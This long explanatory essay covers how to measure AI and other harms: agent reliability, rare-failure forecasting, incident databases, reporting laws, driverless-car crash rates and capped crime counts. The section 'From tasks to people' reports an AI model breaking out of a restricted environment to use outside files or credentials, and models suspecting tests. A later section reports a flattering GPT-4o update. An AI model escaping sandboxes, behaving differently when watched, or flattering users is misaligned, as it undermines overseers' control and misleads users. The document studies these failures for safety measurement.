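Opus 5's failure rate is 21% lower than Kimi-K3's, and it failed at least once on 36% fewer tasks. The second difference is larger because Opus 5's failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, whereas saturation would make it smaller than the first. This matters to a business that can choose what to automate, because it could give Opus 5 the tasks that the model has always done correctly and keep people on the others.

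Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 89.35% of tasks, including about 11% in which it succeeded every time. It had mixed results in about 78% of tasks and failed every time in the remaining 11%. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after valid actions, so a company that counted only error messages would have missed them.

A few runs per task can only roughly separate consistent failures from occasional ones. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in all three attempts for 15 tasks and in at least one attempt for 26. In another group, these two counts were equal for GPT-6 Astra, so it either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three. But an agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding three times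 in a row, so three successes are weak evidence of reliability.

Like a count of people affected, pass^k can stay the same while results improve on some tasks and worsen on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore ran the same tasks repeatedly under each condition and compared each task's results across conditions.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test without any failures does not prove that failures are impossible. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 had no failures in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, a failure rate above 0.27% would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. But if each scenario either always fails or never does, the test amounts to only 110 observations, and that threshold rises to 2.7%. Both thresholds apply only to scenarios like those in the test. OpenAI's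 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Failures too rare to appear in a test can still be numerous after release. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 queries on average. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a million queries from users would produce about ten failures.

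Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. They measured how likely each query was to produce a bad answer, even if no bad answer appeared. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, or a key word within it, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers.

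They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest failure probabilities. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have failure probabilities of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest 0.1% of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 10^−1.8, so in a release with 100,000 queries, the riskiest query would be expected to fail about once in 60 attempts.

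Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

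An error of a factor of ten is large, but a developer may still be able to tell whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands. The forecasts' main weakness is the assumption that users' queries resemble the test queries. If one query in 100,000 fails half the time for a reason that affects no other query, a test with 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and the ten riskiest test queries will show no sign of it. Forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test.

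Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one query fails when each gets a single answer. This is the right measure for a disaster that must never happen. It is less useful for less serious failures, because it barely changes once it is close to 100%. In the example with a million queries and ten expected failures, halving the failure rate would prevent five failures but lower the probability of at least one failure only from nearly 100% to 99.3%.

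### From tasks to people

None of these results measures how many people a model will harm, because developers choose difficult test prompts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by breaking out of a restricted environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This is good evidence of improvement under pressure, but 3.1% is not an estimate for ordinary tasks. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour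 in real use harder to predict.

Each scenario with a failure also counts once, however many people the failure could affect. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, a single weakness could affect everyone whose agent reads it, while another scenario in the same test may never occur in real use.

Even with a perfectly realistic set of prompts, a model's average failure rate does not determine what share of users will have a failure. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. If each user sends 100 prompts chosen at random from the set, 63% of users will have at least one failure with either model. If each user instead sends one randomly chosen prompt 100 times, the share is still 63% with the first model but only 1% with the second.

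Tests based on real work come closer to normal use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tasks may differ greatly from what the public asks for. To estimate the share of users affected, OpenAI would need to know how often users send each kind of request and how often the same person sends it again.

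## Incident reports: counts without a known population

Once an AI system is in wide use, much of what the public learns about its failures comes from incident reports, such as news stories, court filings and company disclosures. These can show that a harm happened and how. But a list of incidents usually omits the total number of people exposed, conversations held or miles driven, so readers can't use it to calculate an incident rate or the share of people affected.

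Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count mixes three things:

**reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported**

A safety measure is usually meant to lower the second factor. If the other two change at the same time, the count can rise even if the measure works, or fall even if it does nothing.

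### Growing use

If a chatbot's use triples and the risk per conversation stays the same, the number of incidents will also triple. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how much this mattered for US chatbot users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They combined published user numbers with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and with OpenAI's test results for successive models. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The third row and the ratios were calculated from their figures.

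| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |

On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell by almost half while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. Database records rose sixfold, so the number of records per harmful conversation rose about 3.6-fold (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). Someone who saw only the records would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

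The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues took the fall from 60% to 33% entirely from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, and applied the results to every company's chatbot. Allowing for errors of this kind, they give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both grew. In the remaining cases, the trends were too unclear to classify.

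Their figures also don't show how many people were affected. The calculation counts each user with warning signs once per week, so the 12 million are user-weeks. They could represent as few as 365,000 people, the number counted in the busiest week, or as many as 12 million.

### Better detection

A count also rises when people get better at noticing or recording incidents. In the Sydney hostels that Lord and colleagues describe, systematic recording raised reported falls by 32%. If a home introduced such recording together with an exercise programme that prevented 20% of falls, its reported falls would still rise by about 6% (0.8 × 1.32 = 1.06). The programme would have to prevent about 24% of falls to keep the count level.

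The share of residents with a recorded fall is less sensitive to missed falls than the fall rate is, because someone who falls often will probably have at least one fall recorded. In the gamma-Poisson model, with the nursing-home values used earlier (a mean of 1.29 falls and a θ of 2.4), recording 32% more falls raises the share by only about 11%. This assumes that staff miss falls at random. If they overlook particular residents, the share could be as far off as the rate.

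The error can also go the other way. A home that blames its staff for falls may lower its count without preventing any.

AI incidents are much easier to miss than falls in a care home. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% of all incidents would end up in the database. Raising the share that gets through one stage from 50% to 75% would increase the count by half.

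A bias that stays constant cancels out when two periods are compared, which is why Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals. But the bias often changes. After a widely reported death or lawsuit, journalists look for similar cases and families are more likely to suspect a chatbot.

One remedy is to count only outcomes that are hard to miss. For injuries from falls, the European falls network recommends counting fractures confirmed by X-ray. But such outcomes are rarer, so a study needs more people or more time to detect an effect.

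### One incident, many people

In the care-home example, one resident could have many falls, but each fall happened to one resident. With AI the reverse is common, because a single faulty update can reach every user at once. The identity that links events to people then needs another term. Count every pair of an incident and a person it harmed, first by incident and then by person. The two totals must be equal, so

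**people affected = incidents × people harmed per incident / incidents per affected person**

Dividing by the size of the population gives the share affected. When each incident harms one person, as with falls, the middle term is 1 and the formula reduces to the basic identity.

Suppose a chatbot company has 11 incidents in a year. Ten harm one person each, and one, a faulty update, harms 990 people. Nobody is harmed twice.

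| Safety measure | Incidents | People affected | People harmed per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1,000 | 91 |
| Prevents the ten small incidents | 1 | 990 | 990 |
| Prevents the faulty update | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Stops the update after a tenth of users have it | 11 | 109 | 10 |

The first measure prevents 91% of incidents but protects only 1% of the people who would otherwise be affected. Stopping the update early protects 89% of them but prevents no incidents, so its benefit would not appear in an incident count.

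One such incident occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the replies could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update within days, but by its own figures about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

An incident count would record this update as one event. Nobody knows how many people it harmed, and most users probably noticed nothing worse than flattery, but harm to even one in 100,000 weekly users would mean 5,000 people harmed. Releasing the update to 1% of users first could have reduced the number exposed by up to 99% without changing the incident count.

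### How the databases count

The AI Incident Database relies on the public and a small group of editors. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. News reports about the same event belong in one record, as do victims who are identified later. A coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, can also count as a single incident, so one record can cover thousands of harms. Editors may also create separate records for notable events within a campaign, so the same harm can appear in two records.

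The AI Incident Database doesn't routinely record how many people an incident harmed. Editors tag the harmed parties by group, such as "elderly scam victims", and name individuals only when there is a good reason. One set of labels in the database has a field for lives lost, but it records only whether anyone died.

A few records that each represent many harms can outweigh all the others in the database, as the chatbot study shows. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each matching record. The two records from 2024 represented two suicides. The twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two records. One was about OpenAI's own estimate of users with suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

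The OECD runs a larger database that language models compile from the news. By early 2026 it held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it leads to actual harm, and as a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The system adds articles to an event for up to four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

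A third collection, AIAAIC, does not count a harm that stays private as an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes it as defining an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public".

Some researchers have tried to fill in the missing numbers of people affected. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than a million people were harmed or exposed to risk. A language model produces these figures from the reports in the AI Incident Database, so they can be no more accurate than the news coverage. Harm and exposure also need to be kept separate. The GPT-4o update exposed far more than a million people, but we can infer little from that about how many it hurt.

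Coverage is uneven too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The count could drop just because one of them stopped submitting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have huge numbers of users, so their high counts don't show that their products are riskier. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure.

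### Legal reporting duties

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report incidents. The main European and Californian reporting rules will produce counts of events, but none of them requires a count of the people affected.

| Law | What companies must report | What it yields | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Events | In practice from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
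| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Events | Since August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Events | Since January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | Referrals, which are neither harms nor people | Annual reports from July 1, 2027 |

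The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One report could concern a single patient or thousands of rejected job applicants. The duty to report under Article 73 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for those systems.

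Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues say that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. They also say the definition is too narrow because it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

SB 53 covers much rarer events, including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Companies report these events to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027. When events are this rare, a count alone is enough to act on, as with the meningitis cases in Oregon.

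The figures under SB 243 will be the hardest to interpret. The law requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for social or emotional relationships, to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. A higher number could be good news, because each referral is a safeguard working, but it could also mean that the chatbot has more users, that more of them are in distress, or that the company has improved its detection. The count also doesn't show how many people were referred, since 10,000 referrals could go to 10,000 people once each or to 500 people 20 times each.

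Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, although a law similar to SB 53 takes effect in New York in 2027. Most AI systems are therefore outside any such requirement.

### Driverless cars and known mileage

Driverless cars are an exception. US companies must report crashes to the national road safety regulator, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes how far its cars travel. The cumulative distance rose from 56.7 million miles in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026. Waymo's cars drove almost four times as far in those 17 months as in all the years before, so at a constant crash rate they would also have had almost four times as many crashes.

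The raw reports still need extensive cleaning. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents because companies had filed updates and duplicates. The researchers removed incidents that took place off public roads, involved a human driver at the controls or weren't real crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 159 of those to the police. In June 2025 the regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting, so later counts will be lower even if the cars crash just as often.

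The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any injury, with a serious injury and with an airbag deployment. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo has since applied the same methods to newer data. The table gives the rates from that newer data and those from Teoh and colleagues, who used about 50 million miles.

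| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployment (Waymo's figures) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Any crash worth reporting to the police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 |
| Injury crash worth reporting to the police (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 |

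The two sets of injury rates differ mainly because the researchers dealt with unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. It also gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues excluded Waymo's minor crashes instead of adjusting the human rate. Both found that injury crashes were about 80% less common with Waymo, so the result probably doesn't depend on either method.

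The results apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also counted 41 reportable crashes for the driverless cars of Cruise, a former competitor, and 64 for Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but a larger share of one crash type doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate. In Waymo's data, there are 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Yet they make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers over the same distance, because other injury crashes have fallen even more.

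### Crashes, vehicles and injured people

Even with known mileage, the comparison depends on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then crash into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and crashes into a car from outside its fleet, its rate is 1 per 100 miles by either count, because the other car and its miles aren't included.

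Comparing the driverless car's rate of 1 with the human crash rate of 0.5 would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous, although each car crashed once in 100 miles. The mistake is easy to make with official statistics. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If injury crashes also involve about 1.8 vehicles each, the same mistake would raise Waymo's rate ratio for injuries from 0.18 to about 0.32.

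Counting injured people has a similar problem, though it seems closer to what matters. If each crash in the example injures two people, the human drivers have one injured person per 100 miles and the driverless car has two. As driverless cars become more common, they will crash into each other more often, and the fleet's total will include the miles driven by both cars. The rate of injured people per mile would then fall even if the cars became no safer. Waymo therefore prefers to count vehicles. Nobody can calculate the rate of injured people from the federal reports, because they give only the most severe injury in each crash and not the number of people hurt.

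Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Crashes damaged only property in 81% of cases when the car was empty and 55% when it was occupied. Part of Waymo's lower injury rate therefore comes from having fewer people in its cars. This benefits a city unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cause more crashes overall. For someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo, injuries to passengers per mile travelled with a passenger are more relevant, but Waymo doesn't publish that mileage.

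## Which measure fits which decision, and what to report

An incident rate counts a person's tenth fall as much as their first, while the share of people affected counts only the first. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much repeated harm to the same person should matter, and that decision can change which intervention looks best.

### The harm function

Let *h*(*n*) be the harm that *n* events do to one person, with *h*(0) = 0. The total harm in a group is the sum of *h*(*n*) over everyone in it. The same total follows from the number of people who reach each count:

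**total harm = people with at least 1 event × harm of a first event + people with at least 2 × extra harm of a second + …**

If every event adds the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of events, so the incident rate is the right measure. If only each person's first event does harm, total harm is proportional to the number of people affected, so the share of people affected is the right measure. If later events add more harm than earlier ones, neither measure is enough, because people with many events account for a larger share of the harm than of the events.

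The table applies four harm functions to the earlier example of 1,000 people, in which 150 have one event and 50 have nine. "Later events add less" uses *h*(*n*) = *n*^0.33, which makes nine events about twice as bad as one. "Later events add more" uses *h*(*n*) = *n*², which makes them 81 times as bad.

| Change in total harm | Only the first event harms | Later events add less | All events are equal | Later events add more |
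|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five events instead of nine for the 50 people | 0% | −7% | −33% | −67% |
| B: prevents all the single events | −75% | −59% | −25% | −4% |
| C: protects a random third of people fully | −33% | −33% | −33% | −33% |
| D: prevents 100 single events but adds two for each of the 50 | −50% | −37% | 0% | +45% |
| E: prevents each event with a probability of one in three | −25% | −25% | −33% | −52% |

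B is the best intervention in the first two columns, and A is the best in the last. A, C and E tie if all events count equally. D either halves the harm or increases it by almost half, depending on the column.

Some comparisons don't depend on the harm function. For any *n*, the number of people with *n* or more events is no higher under B than under D, so B does at least as well as D unless an extra event can reduce harm. Others need only a rough idea of the function. If *h*(*n*) is *n* raised to some power, A prevents more harm than B only when that power is above about 0.9. B is therefore the better choice for a decision-maker who thinks nine events are less than seven times as bad as one.

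### Measuring how harm adds up

Researchers have estimated a harm function for hypoglycaemia, the episodes of low blood sugar that people with diabetes can have. Lauridsen, Lønborg and colleagues (2013), in *Diminishing Marginal Disutility of Hypoglycaemic Events*, used a survey of 8,286 people in five countries. It relied on time trade-offs, which ask how much of their life people would give up to avoid a health problem. For non-severe episodes at night, the fitted function was

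***h*(*n*) = 0.0221 × *n*^0.3277**

where *n* is the number of episodes a year and a harm of 1 is the difference between full health and death. The first episode in a year adds 0.0221, but the 26th adds only 0.0008. Ten episodes are about twice as bad as one.

The value for a single episode is an extrapolation, because the lowest frequency in the survey was one episode every three months. One of the four researchers also worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin.

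The function can greatly change the estimated benefit of a treatment. Prust, Lalama and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin*, applied it to a trial among young people in Tanzania and Bangladesh. A long-acting insulin reduced night-time episodes by 24%, from 109.2 to 83.2 per person a year, but reduced the estimated harm by only 9%. Because episodes were so frequent, the share of people affected over a year would probably have barely changed.

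Prust and colleagues applied the function to each group's average, which can overstate the total harm when people differ. Under this function, two people with 100 episodes each suffer more total harm than one person with 200 and another with none. Analysts should therefore apply a harm function to each person's count before averaging.

Harm doesn't always level off after the first incident. *Sexual harassment exposure among junior high school students in Norway* found worse psychological and social outcomes among students who were harassed more often, although the associations were small. This is a reason not to assume that only the first incident matters, though it doesn't prove that the extra harassment caused the worse outcomes.

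Repeated events can also cause more harm than the same number of isolated events. An older person might recover from one fall but stop going out after three in a month. Some researchers regard domestic violence as a "course of coercive control", in which the pattern matters more than any single incident. They therefore prefer to count victims, but someone assaulted once and someone controlled for years each add one to that count.

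### Ten harms to one person or one to each of ten

Even if ten events harm a person ten times as much as one event does, it is still an ethical question whether ten harms to one person are as bad as one harm to each of ten people.

The simplest view is to add up the harm, which makes the two cases equally bad. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* defends adding up benefits and harms across people by arguing that independent desires add up. Someone who cares about each person's well-being separately should therefore care more when more people are at risk. This is a good argument for giving weight to the number of people affected, but it doesn't show that one person's tenth harm matters less than another person's first.

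On other views, ten harms to one person are worse than one harm to each of ten people. One reason is that the well-being of the worst-off people may deserve extra weight. The philosopher Larry Temkin defends a different principle, Disperse Additional Burdens, on which spreading a burden thinly over a vast number of people can be better than imposing a smaller total burden on a few. Spreading events out raises the share of people affected, so on this principle a higher share can be part of a better outcome.

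*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* objects that the principle conflicts with impartiality. Suppose ten people have well-being levels from 1 to 10. A change raises nine of them by two points each and lowers the best-off person from 10 to 2, so the levels now run from 2 to 11. The worst-off person has 2 instead of 1, the second worst-off has 3 instead of 2, and so on. If it doesn't matter who has which level, the change is an improvement. But Temkin's principle favours the original situation, because the change takes eight points from one person to give each of the others only two.

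A table of events per person, like the list of well-being levels, can show that a group as a whole is better off but not how much any particular person lost. Those who accept the objection can judge an intervention from such a table, but those who side with Temkin would also need to know who became worse off.

The same article describes a case in which small burdens accumulate. A million people drink from a reservoir. Someone can spare a drowning child a burden of 10,000 units by polluting the water slightly, which adds a burden of one unit for each drinker. Temkin's principle supports this choice. But if 30,000 rescuers each make the same choice for a different child, every drinker bears 30,000 units, three times what each child would have borne. A company that approves many small risks one at a time could make a similar mistake. It can guard against this by counting each person's incidents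 across all its products over a long period.

Temkin (2008) also suggests, in *Aggregation Within Lives*, that the objections to simply adding gains and losses across people sometimes apply within a single person's life.

Surveys of the public don't settle the matter. *A Systematic Review of Elicitation Methods for Distributional Preferences in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies, with 6,799 participants, of whether people prefer to concentrate health gains or spread them out. People may prefer to concentrate gains until each person's gain is large enough to matter, and to spread them after that (an S-shaped preference). For example, an extra minute of life for 525,600 people adds up to a year, but many would rather give one person the whole year. The review found little evidence on where that threshold is, and preferences about gains may not apply to harms.

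### When to count events, people or both

The number of events is the better basis for decisions about workload and cost. A nurse has to respond to every fall, so intervention A would save as much work as C even though just as many people still fall. The number of events also measures the total burden on people who already have a recurring problem. The European Medicines Agency cites its own heart-failure guideline, which says repeated events matter because "they represent a large burden to patients".

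The share of people affected is more useful than the incident rate to someone deciding whether to accept a risk. A rate of 0.6 events per person-year could mean that, over a year, 60% of people have one event each or that 6% have ten each. For informed consent, people need to know their chance of being affected during the time they will be exposed, and what is likely to happen to them if they are affected. The share also shows how widely a harm has spread, which helps decide how many people to warn or compensate.

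Preventing the first event can be especially valuable if that event leads to something worse. AstraZeneca argued in its comments to the agency that a hospital stay raises the risk of death in some heart-failure patients, and that trials with such patients should therefore focus on the time to a first hospital stay or death.

Data quality can also determine which measure to use, as with the UK government's target of halving violence against women and girls within a decade. The target's headline measure is the share of people who experienced domestic abuse, sexual assault or stalking in the past year. BBC News' *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says* gives this share as 12.8% of women and 8.4% of men for the year to March 2025.

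The criminologist Sylvia Walby and the statistician Brian Francis objected that this measure leaves out repeat incidents and the seriousness of the violence. Humpherson (2026), in *ONS's combined measure of domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking*, replied on behalf of the UK's statistics regulator that both kinds of measure are important. But he accepted the share because people often hide domestic abuse and sexual assault in face-to-face interviews. The Crime Survey for England and Wales therefore lets people answer these questions privately, and about 3.8 times as many disclose domestic violence this way. However, only the interviews give a usable count of violent crimes.

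The more complete data can therefore be used to calculate only the share of women assaulted. This is a good reason to make the share the headline figure, but not to report it alone, because the share could stay the same even if repeated assaults on the same women fell.

Reviews of falls prevention report both measures, which suits a readership that includes both care-home managers and residents.

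### Number needed to treat

The number needed to treat is how many people must receive an intervention for one more person to avoid the harm. It is 1 divided by the difference between the shares of people affected in the two groups. If an intervention lowers the share from 40% to 20%, the number is 1 / 0.2 = 5.

Some researchers use the difference between event rates instead, which can lead readers to mistake events prevented for people spared. In a trial of inhaled COPD treatments by Kardos and colleagues, patients had 1.4 flare-ups a year on one drug and 0.92 on a combination of two. The researchers reported a number needed to treat of 2.08, which could be read as one in two patients avoiding flare-ups. The share of patients with at least one flare-up in 44 weeks was 49.5% on the single drug and 41.4% on the combination, so about 12 patients had to take the combination instead of the single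 drug for one more to avoid flare-ups over that period.

The gap is even larger in the Newcastle postcard trial. The postcards prevented one repeat episode for every 4.5 people sent them, but kept only one person in about 46 from repeating at all, and the second figure is very uncertain.

The event-based number is the number of person-years of treatment needed to prevent one event. This is useful for estimating costs, so critics who say the number has no valid meaning go too far. It can be less than 1. If a treatment lowers the rate from 1.7 to 0.4 events per person-year, the number is 0.77, because each person-year of treatment prevents 1.3 events on average. "130 fewer events per 100 person-years" gives the same result without suggesting a number of people.

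The people-based number needed to treat can also mislead, because it counts only people who avoid every event. Intervention A helps 50 people, but none of them avoids every event, so it has no such number. A number needed to treat of 12 also doesn't mean that only one patient in 12 benefits, since others may have fewer flare-ups than they would have had without treatment.

The number needed to treat also depends on how long people are observed. In the earlier example, where an intervention lowers everyone's rate from 0.5 to 0.35 events a year, the number is 83 after one month, 10 after one year and 43 after ten years. Suissa, in *The Number Needed to Treat*, notes that simple proportions give wrong values if some people were observed for longer than others. Researchers should estimate the share affected by a stated time, allowing for people who left early.

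### Capped counts

A capped count includes each person's events only up to a limit. Using one amounts to assuming that each event up to the limit adds the same harm and later events add none. A cap of one gives the number of people affected, and no cap gives the number of events, so any other cap is a compromise between the two.

The usual reason for a cap is statistical, as in the US crime survey. From its start in the early 1980s, the Crime Survey for England and Wales counted at most five incidents in any series of similar crimes. Someone who reported 24 similar assaults in a year added only five to the total.

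Walby, Towers and Francis (2016), in *Is Violent Crime Increasing or Decreasing?*, removed the cap from the survey's data for 1994 to 2013/14. The trends depended on what they counted:

| | All violent crime, per 1,000 people | Domestic violence against women, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Fell 4% a year | Fell 10% a year until 2004, then 4% a year |
| Crimes, capped at five | Fell 5% a year | Fell 11% a year until 2005, then no clear trend |
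| All reported crimes | Fell 6% a year until 2008, then rose 5% a year | Fell 9% a year until 2009, then rose 18% a year |

These trends are compatible. After 2009, fewer women were victims of domestic violence, but the women victimised most often apparently suffered many more incidents. A policy-maker who saw only the number of victims would have missed that increase.

However, the size of the rise depends on a small number of people. Respondents could answer "too many to count", which Walby and colleagues treated as 60 crimes, based on earlier research. In 2012/13, about 11 of the 887 reports of violent crime had this answer, adding 660 crimes before weighting. Without a cap, the yearly figures for violent crime were almost four times as volatile. Averaging over three years removed the extra volatility, but real changes then take longer to appear.

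In January 2019 the Office for National Statistics, which runs the survey, replaced the limit of five. The new limit for each type of crime is the 98th percentile of the number of incidents in a series, calculated over three years, with a minimum of five. For violence it has ranged from 9 to 20. The change raised the estimated number of violent incidents by 6% to 32%, depending on the year.

A moving cap can affect the trend. The cap for violence fell from 20 to 14 between the years ending in March 2015 and March 2016. Violence without injury fell by 6% under the new method but rose by 9% under the old one, though neither change was statistically significant. The statistics office says the new method tracks changes in repeat victimisation better. The Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting* reports that the new method left the long fall in crime since 1995 intact but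 made the trends in violence more volatile.

Critics wanted no cap at all. Towers, Walby and Francis said in their response to the office's consultation that the proposals "merely shift the level of this cap". Walby, Francis and Phoenix (2026), in *Re-sexing violent crime*, estimate that the new cap still removes 39% of violent crimes against women and 26% of those against men. They estimate that it removes 59% of serious domestic violence against women and 5% of that against men. Women are the victims of 45% of violent crimes without the cap, and the estimates imply about 40% with it. This difference could affect how much money goes to services for women.

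A cap is therefore defensible for following a national trend from year to year but risky for judging an intervention aimed at the people with the most events. In the 1,000-person example, a cap of five would make A look useless, because A reduces nine events to five and the cap would count both as five. It would also hide the extra events under D. The statistics office also publishes uncapped figures, with a warning about their volatility, and researchers who use a cap in a trial should do the same.

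### What to report

A report on a safety intervention can serve most readers with a short set of figures:

| What to report for each group | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The number of events and the number of people affected, with a rate ratio, a risk ratio and their confidence intervals | Either measure can miss a benefit or harm that the other reveals |
| The observation window and the total exposure | The share depends on the window, and the rate depends on the denominator |
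| How many people had no events, one, two and so on, or at least the average per affected person | Readers can apply their own harm function and see how much a few people affect the result |
| Events and people affected at each level of severity | Ten bruises and ten broken hips are the same number of events |
| Deaths and early departures | They change how long people could have events |

The full distribution of incidents per person is the most valuable addition, because readers can calculate nearly everything else from it if follow-up is equal. It rarely takes more than one extra table in a published trial. If a few people account for much of the difference, researchers can also show how the rate ratio changes when they cap the number of incidents counted per person.

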